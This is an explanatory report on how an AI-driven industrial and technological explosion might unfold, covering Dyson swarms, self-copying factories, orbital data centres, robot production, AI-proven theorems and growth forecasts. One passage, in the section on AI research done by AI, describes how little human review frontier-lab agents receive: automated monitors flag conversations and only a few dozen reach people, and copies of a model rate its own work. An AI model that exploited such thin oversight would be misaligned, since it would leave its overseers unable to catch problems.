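Even the heaviest version would use only a quarter of the asteroid belt's mass, or about 0.2% of Mercury's. The solar system has enough material in total, but not enough of every element. By Binder's figures, this many of his panels would contain roughly 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> kg of iodine. Meteorites typically contain less than one part per million of iodine, so the whole asteroid belt would contain far too little. The collectors would have to use common elements such as iron, aluminium and silicon, perhaps as thin metal mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines.

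### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how fast a swarm could grow comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach. To collect that energy, they proposed turning Mercury into a full Dyson swarm, in a repeating cycle:

1. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers the first mines.
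2. A tenth of the energy launches material into space, for example with mass drivers, which are electric tracks that accelerate cargo without rockets. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost as heat.
3. Half of the material becomes collectors weighing about 4 kg per square metre. Making them and moving them into orbit around the Sun takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury with an overall efficiency of one third, and the mines use it to dig faster.

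In their simulation, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. A billionfold increase in energy would come several years before the end, because it would need only about 1/6,000 of the planet's mass.

The five-year delay largely determines this result. Launching a kilogram of rock takes about 9 MJ, so the total energy used per kilogram is 90 MJ. The half-kilogram that becomes collectors then delivers about 390 watts, or 90 MJ in less than three days. The rest of the five years is spent waiting for new collectors. With a one-year delay, the same figures would give about ten years for the whole planet. Doubling the energy needed per kilogram would matter much less.

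The calculation also assumes that mines, smelters and launchers multiply as fast as the power supply, more than a hundredfold every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg don't estimate how long these machines would take to build copies of themselves. The project would also need a very large mine from the beginning, because the first square kilometre of panels would supply about 3 gigawatts (GW, 10<sup>9</sup> watts), enough to launch a million tonnes of rock a year.

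Heat would also slow the disassembly of Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a post by the blogger thequantummilkman, points out that near the end, much of the Sun's output would be going to one small planet. If all of it turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 K. Keeping the surface below such temperatures would add decades to millennia to the 31 years.

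This is a strong objection to using up all of Mercury, but a much weaker one to a billionfold increase, which would require launching only about 5×10<sup>19</sup> kg of rock. If nine-tenths of the energy became heat on the surface, Mercury could radiate it all in about 30 years at 1,000 K, or in three years if the collectors were ten times lighter. thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids, which have weaker gravity and lose heat more easily because they have more surface for their mass.

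### Factories that copy themselves

Engineers have studied the machines in more detail, though on a much smaller scale. In 1980, participants in a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a "seed" weighing 100 tons. Robots would first melt soil into a platform 120 metres across. Others would dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract metals and other materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts for robots to assemble. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole factory.

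The seed would take a year to unpack, and the factory would then produce its own mass every year. It would need about 1.7 megawatts, though the study's estimates ranged from 0.5 to 11.5. Estimates of the mass ranged from 63 to 146 tons. The study called its figures crude and presented the design mainly as a proof of principle.

Freitas and Merkle describe a plan that called for making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would take 6,000 years to make them. If the number of plants instead doubled every year for twelve years, they could make the same amount in less than three years.

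At one doubling a year, a 100-ton seed would reach the mass of the lightest billionfold system in about 46 years. A system 100 times heavier would take less than seven years longer. This route needs more than 17 or 22 doublings because industry in space would start from almost nothing. Sending a seed a thousand times heavier would save about ten years.

Energy probably wouldn't limit this growth. The lunar factory would use about 540 MJ for each kilogram it made, far more than Binder's panel takes. Even so, the lightest billionfold system would need only about two days to produce the energy required to build it, and the heaviest about six months. A doubling time of a year therefore mostly reflects how fast the machines can work.

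Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, tried to reduce the mass that must be launched from Earth. They would start with about 8 tonnes of equipment that can't fully copy itself. This equipment would build a cruder second generation, two and a half times as heavy, because the first metals made on the Moon would be poor. Later generations would improve somewhat as industry on Earth has since the 1700s. This would take only a few decades because engineers already know the technology.

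In the slower scenario from Metzger and colleagues, rockets deliver 12 tonnes to the Moon over about 20 years, and lunar industry grows to 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, rockets deliver 41 tonnes, and the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. They expect the industry to have millions of times the capacity of American industry a few decades later.

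The model is simple, and small changes in its inputs have large effects. If the machines have sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size. The 3D printers on sale at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour, and at that speed each generation might need as long as ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues think casting parts in moulds could raise the rate to 1 kg an hour. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying people on Earth to operate the robots remotely in the early years.

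A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that this gradual approach could cut the mass launched from Earth more than tenfold. It also estimates that the approach, including a permanent lunar base, would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

None of these studies assumes superintelligent engineers, who might design much faster factories. Binder does assume abundant robot labour, but for a solar farm on Earth.

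### Launches and imported parts

Rockets couldn't carry a billionfold system up from Earth. Even if panels covered all of Earth's land and all their power went into launching the lightest version, lifting its 6×10<sup>18</sup> kg out of Earth's gravity would take about 2,000 years, assuming no losses. Leaving Ceres takes nearly 500 times less energy per kilogram than leaving Earth. Most of the material would therefore have to come from asteroids, moons or small planets, though launch capacity would still limit the size of the seed and how soon it could leave.

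The same limit applies to parts that factories in space can't make. Even if just a millionth of the lightest system's mass came from Earth, that would be 6 billion tonnes. Engineers call a factory's ability to make everything it needs "closure", and the last few parts are the hardest to make. Computer chips are light, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and complicated.

Metzger and colleagues would import electronics at first, then make 90% of them on the Moon, then 95%, 99% and finally all of them. They found that importing only the chips would become too expensive within a few decades, because the amount needed would grow with the industry. They would therefore build chipmaking machines on the Moon, using imported chips to control the first ones. These machines could make less advanced chips at first. However, no factory on Earth can yet make all of its own parts, including chips.

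Raw materials are less of an obstacle than they once seemed. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin doubted that people could settle and manufacture on the Moon, partly because it seemed to lack enough hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon. Spacecraft have since found all three in ice at the Moon's poles.

### Distance and delay

A fuel-efficient trip from Earth to Ceres takes a little over a year. If factories use local materials, only the first machines have to make the trip, so the delay happens once instead of at every doubling. Growth would be slow if every new factory had to wait for parts from another planet.

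Metzger and colleagues planned such a trip, in which six spacecraft would carry a 72-tonne seed from the Moon to the asteroid belt, using about 1,400 tonnes of fuel made on the Moon. People on Earth could operate robots on the Moon despite a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, but robots in the asteroid belt would have to work by themselves. AI that could do all human work would solve that problem.

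Collectors don't have to move close to the Sun either. Sunlight at Ceres is about an eighth as strong as at Earth, so a swarm that stayed there would need eight times the area. With the lightest collectors, the swarm would still use only about 5% of Ceres's mass.

### Using the power and losing the heat

Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that a Dyson swarm could send power to planets and space stations by laser or microwave. Earth could take very little of it. If the swarm raised energy production a billionfold, the waste heat from even one ten-millionth of its output would noticeably warm the planet. Nearly all of the energy would have to be used in space, for example to run computers or build more machines. Using it there would also avoid the need for most of the transmission equipment.

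A vacuum carries no heat away, so everything in space has to cool by radiation. A thin sheet can do this fairly easily. A flat black collector at Earth's distance from the Sun absorbs 1,360 watts per square metre on the side facing the Sun and radiates from both sides. It would settle at about 58 °C, even if all the electricity it made turned back into heat in the collector.

Computer chips are harder to cool because they produce a lot of heat in a small space. The 340 watts from each square metre of collector would need about a quarter of a square metre of shaded radiator at 60 °C, plus pipes or metal to carry the heat there. An allowance of 10 kg per square metre easily covers the added mass. Cooling makes a large swarm heavier, but it doesn't limit total power as it does on Earth, because the swarm's radiating surface grows with its power.

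### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Companies have started to put computers in orbit to use the sunlight there, but only on a tiny scale so far. Payload reported that Starcloud, an American start-up, had launched its first satellite, which carried an Nvidia AI chip. On 31 July 2026, newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) listed that satellite as the only one launched of the 88,000 Starcloud plans.

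SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star.

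The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that this was the first American authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space, and that the FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

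The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, promises a first system built with Nvidia in the last quarter of 2027 and "significant scale in 2028" (OODA Loop, *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*). However, SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and might never become commercially viable (Satellite Today, 2026).

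SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. It would use its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit just twice. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts only about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Across the four cost models he reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 50% more than on the ground to over three times as much. He expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch numbers support his doubts about the near future.

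Even the full constellation would add little to the world's energy supply. If every satellite were a solid disc of solar panels 75 metres across, a million of them would produce about 1.5 TW. That is 7.5% of present energy use, or about a tenth of one doubling. If SpaceX added 100 GW a year, it would need 200 billion years to reach a billionfold increase.

Other companies' projects are at an even earlier stage. Techstrong.it lists Blue Origin, Google and a company called Orbital, which has applied to launch up to 100,000 satellites. Google planned to launch two prototypes in early 2027, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026).

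Sending solar energy from space to the ground is also still at the test stage. In July, the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) licensed a single satellite for Reflect Orbital, which wants to use mirrors in orbit to light the ground after dark. Like the planned data centres, the satellite would arrive in orbit fully built. These projects could show whether chips and cooling systems last in space, but they wouldn't test whether machines can mine an asteroid or build copies of themselves there.

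## What has been observed by late 2026: discoveries, robots, power and consent

By late 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and was leading about a quarter of the research work at one major AI company. This is strong evidence for the first step of the argument, in which AI automates research, at least where research needs only thinking. The later steps had barely begun, so there was much less to observe. Most humanoid robots still did little useful work, and world energy use was growing slowly.

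### From a failed attempt to a proof in three months

In summer 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It states that the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the minimum share of these points proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

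Anthropic published that result on 10 August. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. He guided the early search, and Claude did more of the work near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted it, volunteers certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

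This was the third of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and the second that year. In September, an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied rumours about the proof's origins.

AI also produced mathematical results in bulk. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single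 prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, all the attempts together used about 12,000 hours. That is six years of full-time work for one person, and no mathematician working alone has ever solved hundreds of open problems in a six-year project.

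The release gives less evidence about what happens when very many agents work on the same problem. Because its problems were separate, OpenAI avoided the duplicated effort and waiting that Trammell expects to limit large research teams. Alpöge recognised a useful idea in one of OpenAI's October proofs and had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later, which is some evidence that AI results can quickly build on one another.

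### What a theorem adds to technology

Some of the year's greatest discoveries have almost no immediate practical use. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and computer scientists came to rely on the assumption that none existed.

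Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted that assumption with a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. They also showed how to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network using *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> steps instead of *n*<sup>3</sup>. Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results, and the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They had previously tried similar approaches without success.

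For a list of a billion numbers, changing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring any extra overhead in the new method. It would halve the number of steps only for a list of more than 10<sup>376</sup> numbers, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Later versions may be much faster, since researchers often improve on first methods, but the discovery has so far had no measurable effect on productivity.

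Other results rule technologies out. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent adds up certain products of those numbers, and the determinant adds half of the same products and subtracts the rest. For a table with 100 rows, a computer can find the determinant in about a million steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes around 10<sup>30</sup>. The proofs show that any method of calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the result in a blog post (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

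A day later, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, a calculation that AI chips perform constantly. The exponent, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the tables, is exactly 9/4, ruling out the value of 2 that many experts had expected (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Results like this bring civilisation closer to knowing which technologies are possible, but they don't add any new ones.

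Mathematics can still have large practical effects. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break codes that protect data today, and he is virtually certain that AI companies already have unpublished results in this area. Such results can spread within days through software. Aaronson wrote that the last week of November felt much like he had always imagined the start of a singularity, and he hoped it would stay in "our little corner of the world".

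### Proofs that people can't yet read

Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to do without people because a computer can check the answer. A model can try many ideas and keep the ones whose proofs pass a check in Lean. But a new alloy or a robot hand has to be tested in the physical world, which takes time and equipment.

People have fallen far behind in understanding AI's new proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that she found the AI's paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. He thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone.

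The Riemann proof is even harder to follow. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used AI to write a 265-page guide to it, but two days after the release the guide still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). His own computer check of all 175,187 files in the proof found no errors.

An AI can use another AI's theorem as soon as the proof checker Lean accepts it, even if no person understands the proof yet. If people had to understand each discovery before anyone could use it, they would soon limit the pace of research. In engineering, people would probably insist on understanding a design for a reactor or a drug before approving it, so delays could be much longer there than in mathematics.

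### AI research done by AI

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research in particular. Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures use a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

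Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or worked alongside people in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had done.

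Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes when rating their own contributions, so it would help if other people rated a sample. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error unless the raters began giving much higher ratings for similar work.

The share of tasks led by Claude does not measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% of tasks led by Claude used to take 26% of the time and now take no human time, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Help with the remaining tasks could raise this figure, while time spent supervising Claude or waiting for experiments would lower it. At 90%, the same calculation would give a tenfold speed-up, so handing over the last few tasks would speed up research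 far more than handing over the first 26%.

People already check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and automated monitors flag about 100,000 conversations a week. IT之家 reports that only about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. This little human review needn't slow research much, but people then depend on the monitors to notice problems.

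These figures clearly show that AI is taking over research work. Whether AI progress will then sustain itself depends on how much better the software becomes for each doubling of research effort, which the figures don't measure. Measuring it would require companies to publish how fast their software improves and how much human effort, AI effort and computing power went into it.

### A drug that still has to wait

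Drug development has changed much less. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well.

Even if a thousand excellent drugs were designed tomorrow, they would have to go through trials like this one, so under present rules most would not reach the public until after 2030. One drug is also too little evidence to show whether drugs found with AI succeed more often than others. If they do, the first benefit will be fewer failed trials. Trials will get shorter only later, if regulators come to trust AI's predictions.

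### Robots

Robot production is growing quickly, but from a small base where it matters most. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, puts the average doubling time across five kinds of robot at about three years.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
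| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable. Production can double easily while it is growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Reaching Shulman's estimate of a billion humanoids a year would take about 16 more doublings, or 8 years at the humanoid rate and 48 years at the average rate for all robots.

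Price is no longer the main obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Binder thinks robot hands are already good enough for much industrial work if a capable AI controls them. Robotic arms have been strong and precise for more than half a century, but someone had to program every movement. When Binder wrote in August 2026, AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes.

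If AI suddenly made robots capable of most manual work, manufacturers would run short of precision reducers first. A reducer is a set of gears that turns the fast, weak rotation of a motor into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The humanoids Denain and Rivière consider each have six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. If no other industry used any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about five doublings above production in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit to about 170,000 a year. Simple grippers are enough for much warehouse work, though.

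This shortage looks temporary. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already plentiful. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint and usually more than two years in Western countries, though a Western car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

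Wartime production gives some idea of how fast industries can grow when money hardly matters. The doubling times below follow from the study's growth rates.

| Product | Yearly growth before the surge in demand | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
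| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

Four of the six industries doubled in about a year or less, close to Binder's estimates for a whole automated economy. But governments did this by taking factories, metal and workers from other industries, and a whole economy has no other industries to take from. The American effort also ended as soon as the government stopped buying. The examples are better evidence for a fast start for robots than for thirty doublings in a row.

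Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At Binder's rate, with each robot doing the work of about four people, ten million robots would do the work of 40 million people, or a little over 1% of the world's workers.

None of this tests whether industry can expand without human labour, because people still build and staff the factories. Denain and Rivière also deliberately leave out robots that build robots. The earliest direct evidence would come from robot factories, if the number of people needed per robot fell steeply or if crews of robots began to build new factories much faster than people do.

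### Energy and output

World energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA. At that pace it doubles every 53 years. Solar power is the main exception. Davidson and Hadshar noted that the number of solar panels doubles about every two years, but solar still supplies too little of the world's energy to raise the total much.

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment driven by AI. Building data centres raises output immediately, whether or not their AI later makes anyone more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Explosive growth would mean world output growing by about 30% a year.

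Neither a technology explosion nor an industrial explosion has shown up in the economic statistics. This is only weak evidence against one starting soon, because the early stages wouldn't be visible there. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's research equation, doubling research effort multiplies progress by 2<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 1.7. If AI doubled the world's research effort tomorrow, productivity growth would at first rise from 1.25% to about 2.1% a year. That change could easily be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and it would take years to appear because firms need time to use new ideas.

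A small, fast-growing industry would take even longer to show up in energy totals. Suppose that robot-run factories used 0.01% of the world's energy and doubled that amount every year. After seven years they would use only about 1.3% of today's total, but six or seven years after that they would use as much as the whole world does now. Totals for the world economy would therefore give very little warning of an industrial explosion, though they can confirm that one has happened.

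### Local votes against data centres

People may also block the growth. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

The results don't measure support for superintelligence or robot factories, because voters weren't voting on either. But their complaints suggest what a much larger expansion would face. Binder expects that in the first years of an industrial boom, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. People would pay more and live beside more building sites well before robots made anything cheaper for them. If higher electricity bills are already enough to turn towns against data centres, opposition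 could become much stronger during that period.

A local vote usually affects where a company builds more than whether it builds. A developer that loses in one town can try another, and satellite operators don't need any town's permission. Local refusals would limit total growth only if they became so common that suitable sites ran out, or if they led national governments to act.

### Regulation against rivalry

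National governments have much stronger powers. They can refuse permits, limit electricity connections, tax robots or control exports. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. A lasting limit on industrial growth would be far harder to keep than a temporary control on one model.

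Some people in the AI industry want limits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies and governments to work together to slow the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expects its figures on automated research to change if that happens.

Binder argues that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but almost certainly not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would take the factories and the profits. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots, and they would always be tempted to break the agreement.

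His argument is strongest when growth is fast. Suppose the restrained countries' industrial capacity stayed the same, and a country with 1% of that capacity allowed full automation. If its industry doubled every year, it would catch up in less than seven years. If it reinvested only half of its output, which Binder says would mean doubling every 20 months, it would take about 11 years. If two countries both double their output every year and one is two years ahead, it has four times the output of the other.

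By the same calculation, the other countries would have several years to respond while they are still much stronger. In the first years, a small country would have to import advanced chips, machine tools and probably many of its robots. Countries that agreed on a limit could refuse to sell these to anyone who broke it. Advanced chips would be the best point of control, because very few companies can make them or the equipment that prints them. Reducers would be a poor one, since new manufacturers can start making them fairly easily. Export controls would fail if robots worked well on older chips, or if a major chip-producing country left the agreement.

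To keep growth low for decades through regulation, the countries that control the essential equipment would have to agree on limits, be able to detect large hidden factories, and keep cooperating even though each could gain by leaving. Detection is easier because large solar farms and smelters are hard to hide from satellites. A country that wanted to break the limits would need access to the equipment, a government willing to accept the risks, and enough protection from sanctions or attack to get through the early years. A large country such as China or the United States could plausibly meet all these conditions alone, so both would have to take part in any lasting limit.

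The kind of government also matters. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. One possible reason for such an advantage, illustrated by the November votes, is that a government that can overrule local objections can build sooner. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. A government that believed this would find it very hard to limit its own growth while a rival grew.

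Public consent might also matter less as automation advances. Governments have long needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Binder warns that full automation could remove that need, and compares the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. If he is right, voters would have the most influence before and during the first few doublings, while companies still depend on human builders, local land and public electricity grids.

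## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

Economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but to change American economic growth very little. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI company staff and policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before the biggest mathematical discoveries of 2026.

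Respondents read descriptions of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and judged how likely each was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. It does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and 39% to a slow one.

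The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in US GDP.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

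The rapid scenario is close to what Binder assumes when he calculates that an automated economy could double about once a year, whereas at 3.5% growth, doubling takes 20 years. Part of this gap comes from measurement, since GDP can grow slowly while physical output rises quickly, and part comes from adoption. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were reminded in the instructions that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could delay its use.

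The Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Populations are ageing, and trade wars or conflicts could hold growth back. Several economists pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. Others thought GDP would be lower if many people stopped working.

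Slow adoption is the most convincing of these reasons, because every earlier technology of this kind was adopted slowly. Construction delays explain much less, because the automated economy in Binder's model still grew more than ten times as fast as today's with a two-year delay for buildings. People leaving work is a weak reason in the rapid scenario, where machines could do their jobs.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap between high and low growth forecasts largely to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists don't. That may be true of published estimates, but in a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and AI specialists gave nearly the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, 61% and 62%. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth was about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

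In the rapid scenario, the median AI specialist's 80% range for growth around 2050 ran from 2.3% to 9.3%, but some specialists forecast well over 10%. When the researchers pooled everyone's probabilities, they counted any growth rate above 10% as 10%, so the pooled results can't show how likely the respondents thought 30% growth was.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and the median answer was 2047.

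### Named forecasts side by side

The best-known individual forecasts are mostly about what would happen after AI reached some level of ability, so they can't simply be ranked from slow to fast.

| Who | What they expect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after superhuman AI | A vast population of AI agents would invent quickly and build better successors |
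| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade, more likely than not | AI research effort would grow far faster than human effort |
| Binder | Industry doubling about once a year after full automation | American data on what industries need to copy themselves |
| Hanson | Output doubling every week to a month after the next transition | Farming and industry brought jumps of similar size |
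| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth, but AGI only after 2045 | An economy could manufacture its own workers |
| Epoch AI | Very fast improvement in AI is plausible, but the dates of particular technologies are unknown | Hardly anyone has studied how hard those technologies are |
| Median economist in the survey | US growth of 3.5% around 2050, even with rapid AI progress | Slow adoption, bottlenecks and an ageing population |

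In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but were convinced that explosive growth would come, which is an unusual combination. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself without agreeing with the economists about growth.

Cotra's forecast has the most demanding requirements. Binder's estimate depends on machines that can do existing industrial jobs. Cotra's also depends on AI solving engineering problems whose difficulty nobody has measured, so her dates could be far too early even if industry doubled every year.

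### Could energy use rise a thousandfold?

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue published on the online forum LessWrong in November 2023, Habryka asked the forecasters Cotra, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) when energy use would reach a thousand times its present level. Energy use would have to double ten times to reach that level, which by Binder's figures is about as much as solar panels could supply if they covered all of Earth's land and oceans.

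Kokotajlo's median date was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. They also disagreed about how soon AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo later explained that he expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a robot economy that copies itself within about three years after that. Ten doublings in those three years would mean one about every three and a half months. That is slightly faster than Binder's central range of four to eight months for an economy using the best existing methods, but far slower than his 16-day energy limit.

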